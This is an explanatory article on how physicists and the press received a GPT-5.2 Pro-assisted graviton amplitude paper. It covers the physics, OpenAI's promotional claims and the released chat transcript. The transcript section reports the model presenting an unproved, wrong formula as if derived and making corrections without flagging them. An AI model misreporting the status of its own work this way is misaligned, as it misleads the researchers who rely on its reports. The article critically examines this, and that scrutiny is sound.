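# How physicists and the science press received the GPT-5.2 Pro graviton amplitude paper

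## What the graviton paper shows

"Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero" is a preprint that OpenAI announced on 4 March 2026. Four of its five authors are theoretical physicists: Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, David Skinner of Cambridge, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, and Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI. The fifth, Kevin Weil, is an OpenAI executive. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the authors relied on the company's language model GPT-5.2 Pro for much of the derivation.

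In a quantum description of gravity, the graviton is the particle that carries the force, as the photon carries light. Nobody has detected one, and the paper is a calculation that offers no prediction for an experiment. Textbook arguments assign the value zero to a whole family of graviton interactions. The paper shows that the value is not zero for certain momenta, and computes it. A month earlier, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), by the same five people, had done this for gluons, the particles that bind quarks together inside protons. Much of the public reaction concerns that gluon paper, or both papers at once.

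### Amplitudes, helicity and a formula from 1986

Physicists use a scattering amplitude to compute the probability that particles interact in a given way. The standard way to calculate one is to draw Feynman diagrams, in which lines represent particles and the points where lines meet, called vertices, represent interactions. Each diagram translates into an algebraic expression, and the amplitude is the sum of these expressions. Diagrams without closed loops, which look like branching trees, give the first approximation to the amplitude, known as tree level. Both papers calculate only tree-level amplitudes.

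An amplitude depends on the particles' helicities as well as their momenta. A particle has plus helicity if its spin points along its motion and minus helicity if its spin points against it. Physicists label every particle as though it were outgoing, as Physics Today's *Lovely as a Tree Amplitude* (2004) explains, so an incoming particle's actual helicity is the opposite of its label. A single-minus amplitude has one particle labeled minus and the rest labeled plus.

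Gluons and gravitons are both massless and have two helicities. Gluons also carry a charge called colour, which lets physicists split a gluon amplitude into pieces in which the particles have a fixed order. Gravitons have no colour and therefore no such order, so any of them can combine with any others. Even for gluons in a fixed order, the number of diagrams grows quickly. *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013), a textbook by Henriette Elvang and Yu-tin Huang, gives 3 diagrams for four gluons, 10 for five, 38 for six and 154 for seven. Gravity calculations are more complicated because Einstein's theory, expanded around flat space, contains vertices at which any number of gravitons meet.

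Better variables simplify some of this. The momentum of a massless particle factorizes into two spinors, λ and λ̃, each with two components. For each pair of particles i and j, we can form two products, an angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ from the λ's and a square bracket [ij] from the λ̃'s. Each bracket changes sign when i and j are swapped, and is zero when its two spinors are proportional. The squared total momentum of the pair is ⟨ij⟩ × [ij].

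In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor used brackets like these to propose the tree amplitude for any number n of gluons when exactly two of them, r and s, have minus helicity. Apart from standard factors it is

⟨rs⟩⁴ / ( ⟨12⟩ ⟨23⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩ )

One fraction replaces all 154 diagrams for seven gluons, and far more when there are more gluons. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved the formula two years later. Because of the formula, finding other enormous sums that reduce to one line, and working out why they do, became a lasting goal of the field. Guevara and colleagues take such simplifications as a sign that the present understanding of the quantum laws is seriously incomplete and that a more efficient formulation must exist.

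The two-minus amplitudes are called "maximally helicity violating" (MHV) because amplitudes with one minus or none were thought to be zero at tree level.

### Why physicists expected zero

The usual argument counts powers of momentum. Each gluon enters the calculation with a polarization vector ε that encodes its helicity. The amplitude is a number, so each polarization vector must appear in a dot product with either a momentum or another polarization vector. A tree diagram with n external gluons has n polarization vectors and at most n − 2 vertices. Momenta in the numerator come only from vertices, at most one from each, so at least two polarization vectors have no momentum to pair with. Every term in the amplitude therefore contains at least one product εᵢ·εⱼ.

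The polarization vector of a plus-helicity gluon a has the form

ε⁺ₐ = √2 |a]⟨r| / ⟨ra⟩

where r is a reference spinor. Anyone may choose r freely, because the final answer does not depend on it. If all the plus gluons share the same r, every product between two of them vanishes. If r is also the λ of the minus gluon, the products involving that gluon vanish too. Every term in the amplitude then contains a factor of zero.

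This argument has been standard teaching for decades, and appears in Lance Dixon's 1996 lectures, *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, and Clifford Cheung's *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017). The outcome is the same for gravity, although the count differs. A graviton's polarization is a product of two gluon-type vectors, so n gravitons have 2n of them, while the vertices contribute at most 2(n − 2) momenta.

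A second way to see the zero is closer to the calculation in the graviton paper. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, starts from a current, which is an amplitude with one leg unfinished. To complete that leg, one multiplies the current by the particle's squared momentum and then lets the squared momentum go to zero, as it must for a massless particle. In most theories the current contains a matching denominator, so the product stays finite and nonzero. For all-plus currents the matching denominators cancel in the sum over all diagrams, so the product goes to zero.

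### The step that fails

Setting r equal to λ₁, with particle 1 as the minus gluon, turns the denominator ⟨ra⟩ into ⟨1a⟩. This works at generic momenta, but where ⟨1a⟩ = 0 the polarization vector becomes infinite, so the choice is not allowed and the argument proves nothing. Dixon warns about this kind of singular denominator in his lectures, though for a different amplitude. Miller's version has the same gap, because the only denominators left in the current are angle brackets, and the current diverges when they vanish.

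Guevara and colleagues state that the amplitude can be nonzero only where every angle bracket vanishes, ⟨ij⟩ = 0 for all pairs, while the square brackets [ij] need not. They call this set of momenta the half-collinear regime. (They also cite a remark by Edward Witten, from a paper of 2003, that already placed these amplitudes at a single point in another mathematical space.)

No real particles in our universe can satisfy this condition with nonzero square brackets. In ordinary spacetime, with one time and three space dimensions, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ up to a sign, so when ⟨ij⟩ vanishes, [ij] does too, and the two particles travel in parallel. For only one kind of bracket to vanish, λ and λ̃ must be independent. They are independent if momenta are complex, or in Klein signature, a spacetime with two time and two space dimensions that physicists use as a mathematical setting rather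 than a model of the world.

The abstracts of both papers mention Klein signature and complex momenta, but only the Klein signature case is firmly established. Guevara and colleagues say only in a footnote that they believe single-minus gluon amplitudes also exist for complex momenta. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, hold that for complex momenta the old statement is literally true, because the amplitude is zero as an ordinary function of complex variables.

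The new amplitudes are distributional, meaning that they consist entirely of terms with delta functions, which are spikes with zero width and finite area. These spikes come from factors like 1/x in Feynman diagrams, where x is a squared momentum. The standard rules add a tiny imaginary part iε to x to avoid dividing by zero. For real x, as ε goes to zero, the result is 1/x plus a multiple of a delta function at x = 0. The delta function doesn't affect calculations at generic momenta, so people drop it. Brandhuber and colleagues point out that in Klein signature all tree amplitudes, including the Parke–Taylor ones, contain delta functions in the half-collinear regime. In the single-minus case, the ordinary part is zero and only the delta-function terms remain. The papers divide out the delta functions and some standard prefactors and study what is left, called the stripped amplitude.

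Amplitudes that vanish for all real momenta in our spacetime can still be useful, and three-particle amplitudes are a precedent. With three particles, conservation of momentum forces either all the λ's or all the λ̃'s to be proportional, and three-particle single-minus amplitudes have long been known to be nonzero there. The textbook by Badger, Henn, Plefka and Zoia, *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023), therefore restricts the vanishing rule to more than three particles, and Miller treats the three-particle case as the first member of the new family. These three-particle amplitudes don't exist for real momenta in ordinary spacetime either, but, as Brandhuber and colleagues note, physicists use them to build the larger tree amplitudes through a recursion known as BCFW. Nobody has shown that the new amplitudes have a comparable use. Guevara and colleagues write of the gluon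 amplitudes that their structural role "remains to be understood".

### The gluon formula

For gluons the stripped amplitude depends only on the signs of square brackets. Write sg[ij] for the sign of [ij], either +1 or −1. With three gluons the stripped amplitude is sg[12]. With four it is

½ ( sg[23] · sg[41] + sg[12] · sg[34] )

which is always 1, 0 or −1. The expressions grow fast. There are 8 terms at five gluons and 32 at six, after which the authors remark, "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

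They found one for a restricted set of momenta, in which a single gluon comes in and decays into all the others. There the stripped amplitude is a product of n − 2 factors:

½ ( sg[m, m+1] + sg[1, 2+…+m] ), for m from 2 to n − 1

where [1, 2+…+m] means the bracket of λ̃₁ with the sum of the λ̃'s of gluons 2 to m. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, and so is the product. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured this formula and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The authors then checked it by hand against the recursion and against several identities that any gluon amplitude must satisfy.

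### The graviton formula

The graviton paper runs the same programme without a fixed order of particles. It starts from a Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large currents out of small ones. Take a set S of plus-helicity gravitons and split it into two groups, A and B, in every possible way. For each split, multiply the current of A by the current of B and by the square of [A,B], the bracket between the summed λ̃'s of the two groups. Add up the splits and divide by the squared total momentum of S:

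F(S) = 1 / (P² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² F(A) F(B)

The recursion starts with F = 1 for a single graviton. The gluon recursion has the same form, except that [A,B] appears to the first power and only splits that respect the colour order contribute. Completing the last leg by Miller's method then gives the amplitude. Keeping the iε at every stage preserves the delta functions.

They solve this recursion in general as a sum over trees. These are not Feynman diagrams, although the word is the same. Draw one dot for each graviton and join the dots with lines so that everything is connected and no loop closes. A line between dots u and v contributes the size of their square bracket, |[uv]|, times a switch that is 1 or 0 depending on the signs of certain brackets. Sums of this type sit at each branching point of a larger tree that records how the gravitons group together. For four gravitons the whole apparatus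 boils down to

M₄ = ½ ( |[12]| · |[34]| + |[13]| · |[24]| + |[14]| · |[23]| )

At five gravitons the general expression already has 44 terms once one expands the vertices.

The simple formula holds in what the authors call the decay region. To describe it, write each λ̃ as ω(1, z̃), where ω plays the part of an energy and z̃ of a direction, so that

[ij] = ωᵢ ωⱼ (z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)

Graviton n is incoming and has negative ω, while all the others are outgoing and have positive ω. Conservation of momentum makes z̃ₙ the average of the outgoing z̃'s, weighted by their ω's. The extra condition is that exactly one outgoing graviton lies on one side of this average and the rest lie on the other. With three outgoing gravitons, this always holds up to relabelling, unless one sits exactly at the average. With four, it can fail because two may lie on each side.

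Label the outgoing gravitons in order of z̃, with the outlier last. The switches now turn off every tree except those in which each dot's path to the outlier passes only through higher and higher labels. A result from graph theory, the directed matrix-tree theorem, sums the surviving trees into a product:

M = ( [21] + [31] + … + [n−1, 1] ) × ( [32] + … + [n−1, 2] ) × … × [n−1, n−2]

For five gravitons, the product is ([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]. For ten gravitons, there are 4,782,969 trees on the nine outgoing dots. Of these, 40,320 survive, and the product replaces them with eight factors. Each is a soft factor, the quantity by which an amplitude changes when one adds a very low-energy graviton.

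Other physicists have since reached the same amplitudes by different routes. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) matches the gluon and graviton results using a formulation called light-cone gauge. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS$_4$* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude from a calculation in curved spacetime.

### Four gravitons by hand

A small case shows the general and the simple formula agreeing. Take these values:

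| Graviton | ω | z̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 |

Graviton 4 comes in and the other three go out. The ω's add up to zero, and so do the products ωz̃ (0 + 1 + 5 − 6), so momentum is conserved. Gravitons 1 and 2 have z̃ values below z̃₄ = 2 and graviton 3 has one above it, so graviton 3 is the outlier and these momenta are in the decay region.

The square brackets are [12] = −1, [13] = −5, [14] = 6, [23] = −4, [24] = 3 and [34] = −9. The general formula gives

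½ ( 1 × 9 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 4 ) = ½ ( 9 + 15 + 24 ) = 24

and the product formula gives

( [21] + [31] ) × [32] = ( 1 + 5 ) × 4 = 24

The second line shows the trees. Three dots can be joined into a tree in three ways. The tree that joins 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 contributes 1 × 4 = 4, and the one that joins both 1 and 2 to 3 contributes 5 × 4 = 20. The third joins 2 to 3 through 1. Its labels go down before they go up, so its switch is off and it contributes nothing.

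At the same momenta, the four-gluon formula gives 1 for the gluon order 1234, 0 for 1342 and −1 for 1423. These values add up to zero, as one of the standard gluon identities requires. They stay fixed under small changes of momentum and then jump, whereas the graviton value varies continuously.

### Self-dual gravity and its symmetry

The motivation for studying this exotic case is self-dual gravity, a simplified version of Einstein's theory whose spacetimes contain only plus-helicity gravitational waves. Miller explains that this theory has nontrivial real solutions in Klein signature but not in ordinary spacetime. Its only kind of vertex has two plus legs and one minus leg, so every tree diagram built from it has exactly one external minus leg, and single-minus amplitudes are the only tree amplitudes the theory can have. Miller also shows that they equal the single-minus amplitudes of Einstein's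 full theory, because every vertex that the simplification drops would add another minus leg. The paper can therefore use the simpler theory's recursion to derive a result about full gravity.

The classical equations of self-dual gravity are exactly solvable and have a rich set of solutions. Tree amplitudes should contain the same information as the classical theory, but if they all vanish beyond three particles, it is hard to see how they could encode those solutions. Guevara and colleagues raise this puzzle for self-dual Yang–Mills theory, the gluon counterpart, and suggest that the new amplitudes could "potentially" resolve it. Neither paper reconstructs the classical solutions from the amplitudes.

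The solvability goes together with an infinite-dimensional symmetry called Lw(1+∞). Its core, w(1+∞), is the algebra of functions on a plane under the Poisson bracket from classical mechanics. The L stands for "loop" and means that each element also carries an integer label. In Miller's description, a transformation adds a plus-helicity graviton to the spacetime. Combining two transformations with spinors λ̃₁ and λ̃₂ yields a third with spinor λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ and strength proportional to [12]. OpenAI traces the symmetry to Roger Penrose's work on classical gravity half a century ago and adds that many physicists expect it to matter for quantizing gravity. With all the tree amplitudes at zero, though, the symmetry had nothing to act on at tree level.

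The graviton paper provides amplitudes for the symmetry to act on. The symmetry imposes equations on amplitudes, called Ward identities, and here the identity gives each amplitude in terms of smaller ones. The calculation removes one plus-helicity graviton, s, and adds its λ̃ to that of each remaining graviton i in turn. Each choice of i gives a smaller amplitude, which is multiplied by |[si]|. The full amplitude is half the sum of these products. The calculation starts from the three-graviton amplitude, |[12]|.

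The worked example follows the recipe. Removing graviton 1 and giving its λ̃ to graviton 2 leaves a three-graviton amplitude of |[34]| = 9, with weight |[12]| = 1. Giving it to graviton 3 leaves |[24]| = 3 with weight 5, and giving it to graviton 4 leaves |[23]| = 4 with weight 6. The weighted sum is 9 + 15 + 24 = 48, and half of that is 24. The general four-graviton formula is this recipe applied once. In the decay region, the authors show that the product formula satisfies the identity for any number of gravitons.

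### What remains open

No simple formula is known for general half-collinear momenta. Outside the decay region the amplitude is still a sum over trees, and the graviton paper gives a reason to doubt that it will simplify in the same way. Each switch depends on the structure of the whole tree and not only on the two dots a line connects, so the matrix-tree theorem does not apply. The paper concludes that this rules out a simple counterpart to the determinant that Andrew Hodges found for two-minus graviton amplitudes. The graviton product is also narrower in scope than Parke and Taylor's fraction, which holds at all generic momenta, because it covers only one region of a regime that is itself a thin slice of Klein space. The gluon paper is more hopeful, and says that other variables or a clever continuation might produce something simpler outside the decay region too.

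The product formula follows from the recursion and the matrix-tree theorem alone, but the claim that Lw(1+∞) generates the amplitudes also needs what the abstract calls "suitable analyticity assumptions". Walls where some bracket changes sign divide the decay region into chambers. The paper assumes that the amplitude is smooth inside each chamber, and that the removed graviton's ω is small enough that transferring its λ̃ to the others never moves them across a wall. It then verifies the identity chamber by chamber. The paper does not settle whether the symmetry fixes the amplitudes for all half-collinear momenta without those assumptions.

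## How OpenAI and the authors presented the result

Most of what outsiders know about the AI's part in the two papers comes from people with a stake in the matter. Lupsasca wrote OpenAI's announcements of both. According to the Harvard Gazette's article on the gluon paper, *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, he took leave from Vanderbilt to become the first hire of OpenAI for Science, a programme that recruits academics to improve the company's models at mathematics and physics. Weil, the programme's vice president according to Fortune (2026), led it, and both papers list him as an author "on behalf of OpenAI". Strominger supervised Lupsasca's doctorate at Harvard, was the first physicist Lupsasca invited to OpenAI, and in both papers thanks the company for its hospitality. Guevara worked with Strominger at Harvard from 2020 to 2024. The acknowledgments list no OpenAI support for Guevara or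 Skinner.

Weil has since left OpenAI, announcing on 17 April that he was stepping down, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). He still makes the same case for the technology. In *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026), he argued in June that models are beginning to solve problems beyond what people already know.

The five authors watched the work happen, so their account is worth having, but it matters how much of it they supported with evidence readers can check.

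### The February headline

The framing dates from 13 February, when the company announced the gluon paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits a single model in its title, but Lupsasca's text describes work by three physicists and two AI systems. The physicists, who were authors on the paper, had established that the amplitude was nonzero and worked it out by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and guessed the general formula from the pattern. Then "an internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2" (scaffolding is software that organizes a model's work on a long task) spent roughly 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

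The paper includes both the formula and the proof, so anyone with the training can check them. The models' contributions are harder to check because the February post links to the preprint but not to any record of what either system was given or wrote.

Lupsasca discussed the work on a podcast, Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), recorded in mid-March and released on 5 May. He said the team deliberately withheld the formula from the internal model so that its answer would count as independent confirmation. But they had already found the region of momenta where the amplitude simplifies, and they asked the model about that region. Nobody has a simple formula outside it, so finding the region was a good part of the problem.

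On the podcast, Lupsasca also credited GPT-5.2 Pro with finding the region. He said the team had pasted in the five-gluon amplitude, a sum of eight terms, and the model replied that under one extra assumption it reduced to a product of three. At some point the model reported that it had written a program and checked about 5,000 possibilities. When a host asked whether the model had worked this out itself, Lupsasca said it had, as far as he knew. This may well be true, but neither the gluon paper nor the February post credits the model with finding the region, and no published chat confirms it. The web page for Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* overstates his claim by crediting ChatGPT with finding the half-collinear regime, which Strominger, Skinner and Guevara had identified about a year earlier. Lupsasca was describing a smaller region inside that regime.

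Another host said that even a beginning graduate student, given the simplified amplitudes for three to six gluons, would find the general formula a natural next step. Lupsasca had already conceded that ordinary algebra software could in principle simplify the amplitudes case by case, although he knew of no way for it to reach the general formula. If the host is right, the best evidence for the headline is the proof, which came from the system that people outside OpenAI could not use.

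Lupsasca made a larger claim to the Harvard Gazette: "It's the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI." The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) repeated the claim more carefully, as "what the group is calling" the first such discovery, even though Strominger is a senior fellow there and Lupsasca and Guevara are former junior fellows. Lupsasca did not compare the result with earlier AI-assisted ones, so "first" and "significant" are his own judgment. He was more cautious when a podcast host asked how important the gluon paper was, answering that it is very hard to know in advance how much impact a result will have.

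### Two outside endorsements

OpenAI ended its February post with comments from two physicists who were not authors. Nima Arkani-Hamed, of the Institute for Advanced Study, wrote that he had been curious about these "highly degenerate scattering processes" for about fifteen years, and he called the new expressions "strikingly simple". His remarks about AI are narrower than the headline. He described the search for simple formulas as "fiddly" work that he had long thought computers might automate, and he said this example was especially well suited to modern AI tools. He hoped to see a general tool for recognizing simple formulas next.

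Nathaniel Craig, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, went further, calling the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and a template for validating insights from language models. He wrote that there was "no question" that dialogue between physicists and such models can generate fundamentally new knowledge. He did not credit the model with doing the work alone.

OpenAI chose the comments from Arkani-Hamed and Craig, and the post includes none from a sceptic. Arkani-Hamed works at the same institute as Guevara and is thanked for discussions in both papers. Both men were commenting on gluons, 19 days before the graviton paper appeared, so quoting them in support of the graviton result goes beyond what they wrote. The March post has no outside comments.

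### Strominger's change of mind

Strominger's praise carries some weight because he was unimpressed at first. He told the Harvard Gazette that early versions of ChatGPT had given him answers that sounded clever but didn't hold up on inspection. When Lupsasca left for OpenAI, Strominger told him that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did. In the spring of 2025, Strominger and his collaborators gave ChatGPT Guevara's long expression for the gluon amplitude. "It just fumbled," he said. After visiting OpenAI, he called the result "incredible" and the latest model "a whole new ballgame".

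The two attempts are a rough before-and-after test, with the same physicists and the same problem, but the model was not the only change. On the second attempt, the group also included Lupsasca, who had spent months learning how to use these systems for physics, and OpenAI gave them access to an internal model. None of the chats from either attempt is public.

In an interview with the Gazette, Strominger left open whether the three physicists would have found the formula without AI. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he said, or maybe never. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the result more boldly in a tweet of 13 February, relayed by the aggregator Blockchain News, that quoted Strominger on AI solving a problem in his kind of physics. Blockchain News took the tweet as a sign that AI can tackle problems beyond human capability, but the Gazette interview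 doesn't support that reading.

### What the March post claims about physics

In its March announcement of the graviton paper, OpenAI is fairly modest about the physics. It calls the result "a small step" towards reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity, and presents it as showing how Penrose's symmetry acts on gravitons in the simplest possible setting. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is about as careful, describing self-dual gravity as a "toy model" that "may shed light on quantum Einstein gravity".

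The authors demonstrate the symmetry claim in the decay region, under the assumptions they list. The "small step" is more of a hope, because a tree-level calculation leaves out the loop effects that any quantum theory of gravity must include.

Both of OpenAI's posts describe the condition for a nonzero amplitude as a special alignment of the particles' momenta, but never mention Klein signature or complex momenta, although the abstracts of both papers do. This omission, which is unrelated to AI, is probably the most misleading thing in the two posts. In February Lupsasca wrote that an interaction many physicists had ruled out "can in fact arise under specific conditions". A reader without a physics degree would take this to mean that real gluons interact this way when their momenta align closely enough. They don't, because the required momenta do not exist in a spacetime with one time dimension.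 On the podcast Lupsasca did mention that the result "has to work in some different signature" of spacetime, while admitting that he was glossing over a lot of details.

### What it claims about the model

Lupsasca made much stronger claims for the model. According to his post, the authors gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. He said it solved the problem with "a beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, and wrote "an excellent preliminary draft of the paper". He added that the extension would have taken human authors considerable time, and that the authors spent much of the period between the two papers checking and writing.

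OpenAI supported the first of these claims better than any it made in February by releasing a 110-page transcript of the initial exchange. How well the transcript supports the word "solved" depends on the prompts, but the papers alone show how much the model had to start from. The gluon proof has three steps: show that one kind of vertex vanishes, show that the recursion then collapses, and evaluate what is left. The graviton proof follows the same steps, as Guevara and colleagues point out, and adds the matrix-tree theorem in the third. On the podcast, Lupsasca first said the model had done the graviton calculation "completely on its own", then corrected himself, saying it had started from the gluon paper.

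He also reported that Guevara and Skinner, who know the subject well, found the use of the theorem surprising. The same field already used a close relative, the ordinary matrix-tree theorem. Applied to a known sum over trees, it gives Hodges' determinant for two-minus graviton amplitudes, a result reviewed in an appendix to the graviton paper. The directed version handles lines with arrows, which the decay region requires. Seeing that the directed version fits was a real contribution, but the model did not have to take the idea from a distant part of mathematics.

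The draft differed from the finished paper. In Latent Space's recording, Lupsasca said that Strominger wrote the abstract and introduction, and that the initial exchange did not include the section on symmetry. Strominger particularly wanted that section, which came from a separate chat that OpenAI has not released. Lupsasca said that in this chat "we led the AI" to explain how the amplitudes fit the symmetry. From the third section onwards, he said, the published paper is very close to what the model wrote.

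Lupsasca told the podcast that the team could have released the graviton paper three days after the first one, but took three weeks because they wanted to be sure. He also had a baby during that time. The dates fit his account, since the February post already mentions that the authors had extended the amplitudes to gravitons. But the authors have not published how they divided their time or whether the checks turned up any mistakes. Whether there were mistakes matters more, because repairing a flawed derivation for three weeks would reflect very differently on the model than confirming a correct one. Lupsasca says the derivation was correct. The formula also has some independent support, because the authors derive it in two ways, one using the symmetry and the other using the recursion.

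### Which model did the work

In the graviton paper's only sentence about AI, Guevara and colleagues credit both GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased OpenAI model with "a significant role at all stages". The March post mentions only GPT-5.2 Pro. Lupsasca said on the podcast that for this paper "we didn't have to use an internal OpenAI model" and that the public model had done it all.

These statements conflict. Perhaps the internal model only helped with checking, and "at all stages" is loose wording. Or perhaps Lupsasca was thinking only of the main derivation. Neither he nor his co-authors have explained. The answer matters for testing the claim, because subscribers can try to repeat the work with GPT-5.2 Pro, but nobody outside OpenAI can use an unreleased model. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro did all the new work, the internal model contributed indirectly. The paper the authors gave GPT-5.2 Pro included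 a three-step gluon proof that Lupsasca says is "basically what the AI came up with", meaning the internal model.

Guevara and colleagues give more detail in the corresponding sentence of the gluon paper, where they state which system conjectured the formula and which proved it. Lupsasca said such remarks should be short because the physics should stand on its own, and nobody reading a twenty-year-old paper wants to hear about the author's floppy disks. That is a fair defence of the graviton paper as physics, since a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. But such a short remark gives almost no support to OpenAI's claims about its model, so the evidence for them has to come from the transcript and from Lupsasca.

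### "Superhuman" and "creative"

Lupsasca made his strongest statements in the podcast, where he said that "AI has become superhuman, at least on certain tasks." His evidence was the gluon formula, a problem that he said had puzzled experts for over a year until AI solved it quickly. The experts were three people, and Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that he typically works on three or four problems at a time, so they weren't working on it full-time that year. The models were much faster than three very good physicists on this calculation, but that doesn't show that no physicist could have done it.

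Later in the conversation he narrowed the claim. He compared the model to an extremely skilled graduate student who can do a hard calculation once someone poses a sharp question, and said the model could not yet identify which question to ask. He also noted that, as of March, AI had not solved a problem that had stumped the whole physics community for decades.

Lupsasca's confidence goes back to an earlier test, which he has described more fully than OpenAI has. OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), published eleven days before the gluon announcement, describes how he gave GPT-5 Pro an equation about black holes whose hidden symmetries he had recently found. "With minimal guidance", the model returned the same symmetries in about 18 minutes. On the podcast, Lupsasca said that the model had first answered, wrongly, after five minutes that there were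 no symmetries. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, suggested an easier question, so Lupsasca posed the same problem for empty space. The model solved that in about nine minutes and then, in the same chat, solved the black hole version. This is still impressive, because Lupsasca published his result after the model's training data ended. But he knew that the first answer was wrong, and a physicist who didn't already have the solution might have believed it and stopped.

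Lupsasca said that working on the problem with GPT Pro "feels like working with a creative collaborator". Strominger had told the Gazette much the same about the gluon work, adding, "You know, that's all psychological, but it felt that way." Lupsasca allowed that creative insight is partly in the eye of the beholder. He said the mathematician Terence Tao had told him that every AI proof Tao had seen, including those that first looked creative, turned out to draw on facts from some obscure reference. Lupsasca replied that his own bar for creativity was lower.

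As further evidence, he said that when he gives the model a page of the paper and asks for the three best follow-up questions, it returns his own top three. He was the only judge of the match. Both papers also include open questions and planned extensions, so a model that had read one of them could have found some of the authors' next questions there.

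## What the published chat transcript shows

The transcript that OpenAI released with the graviton paper supports the main claim about the model. GPT-5.2 Pro worked out the general recursion, found the extra condition that defines the decay region, and proved the product formula there. But its first formula was wrong, and the people prompting it supplied more of the physics than their short prompts suggest.

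OpenAI's *GR singmin* (2026) is a 110-page printout of a ChatGPT conversation. Most of the first 28 pages are the source code of the gluon paper, which someone pasted in, and the last 25 or so are drafts of the graviton paper. The physics takes up about fifty pages in between. The humans sent 15 messages, and the model returned 12 full answers. Nothing identifies who was typing. The interface shows that the model thought for between 17 and 37 minutes per answer, or about five and a half hours in total. It produced the product formula after a little over four hours of thinking.

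### The starting material

In the first message, the user told the model to read the gluon paper and master its two appendices, which contain the gluon recursion and an identity for handling delta functions. In the second, the user asked it to "generalize this paper to the gravity case" and said that the manipulations were the same apart from two key changes.

The user typed in the gravity version of the recursion, so the model did not have to find it. The formula includes a stray equation number, 68.6, so it probably came from another document.

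The other change was to the consistency checks. The graviton amplitude had to stay the same when any two gravitons swapped labels, and it had to obey Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes what happens as one graviton's energy goes to zero. The message gave the theorem as

M(1,…,n) = ( |[12]| + |[13]| + … + |[1n]| ) × M(2,…,n)

This hint was useful because it showed the model that absolute values of brackets would replace the signs in the gluon formula. But it was missing a factor of ½ on the right-hand side, which the model found four answers later.

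### A wrong formula that passed both checks

In its reply, the model guessed a formula that sums over every possible tree connecting all n gravitons. Each line between gravitons i and j has the weight |[ij]|, and each tree contributes the product of its lines' weights. The model called this the "right-looking" formula to aim for and wrote that it had no proof. The person wrote "go ahead", and the model's next answer presented the same formula in a box as though the model had derived it.

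The formula fails for three gravitons, where it gives a sum of three products instead of |[12]|. At the four-graviton momenta of the worked example, it gives 1,278 instead of the correct 24. But it is symmetric under relabelling and obeys the soft theorem in exactly the form the person had written, so a reader who relied on those two checks would have accepted it.

The model had offered to continue in the region with one incoming graviton, which it called SD after a label in the gluon paper's code. The person's next message was "Yes calculate outside of SD first." It is unclear whether they had noticed the error, but to do the general case first, the model had to derive the vertices of its recursion instead of guessing them. Each vertex turned out to be a sum over trees in which every line carries a switch as well as a weight.

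The model was then given the most demanding prompt of the derivation, "verify 6.1 for hatT by performing the explicit LSZ". LSZ reduction is the standard procedure for completing the last leg of a current, and equation 6.1 was the model's unproved statement of the result. The model worked through the reduction one tree at a time and confirmed the equation. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Jakub Krys, who did his doctorate on gluon amplitudes, lists what he describes as all the prompts after the first two. He finds almost no strong steering in them, but his list omits this one.

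When the model wrote out the amplitudes for four and five gravitons, it made two corrections. Its general recursion had wrongly included the minus-helicity graviton among the particles to be grouped, and it now left that graviton out without comment. It also reported the missing ½ in the soft theorem. It suggested removing the ½ by doubling every amplitude, which cannot work because both sides of the equation would double. Removing it would require an extra factor of 2 for each additional graviton. The person kept the ½ and later told the model to put it in the paper.

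### Collapsing the recursion

The model then specialized to the case of one incoming graviton, following the three steps of the gluon proof. Its general recursion uses two kinds of vertex, V and V̄, where V̄ is the same sum over trees as V but with the switches reversed. The first step is to show that V vanishes.

To see how, remove the line between dots u and v from a tree, which leaves two groups, A and B. Write Ω for the total ω of a group, and z̃ with a group's letter for its average z̃, weighted by ω. The model proved that for every tree

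Σ over lines of Ω_A Ω_B (z̃_A − z̃_B)(z̃ᵤ − z̃ᵥ) = Σ over pairs of ωᵢ ωⱼ (z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)²

In the worked example, the tree that joins 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 has two lines, which contribute 6 and 36. The three pairs contribute 1, 25 and 16, so both totals are 42. The total for the pairs is always positive when the outgoing z̃'s differ, so at least one line in each tree must contribute a positive amount. V includes a tree only if every line contributes a negative amount, so it includes none. The recursion then reduces to a single V̄.

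The gluon proof used a similar identity for particles in a row, and the model extended it to trees. Guevara and colleagues only refer to "a tree weighted-variance identity" in the finished paper and don't write it down, so readers who want the proof have to look in the transcript.

At the end of this answer, the model withdrew its early guess, explaining that the guess had ignored the switches still on the lines. It didn't mention that the trees in the guess also had one dot too many.

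### Who raised the matrix-tree theorem

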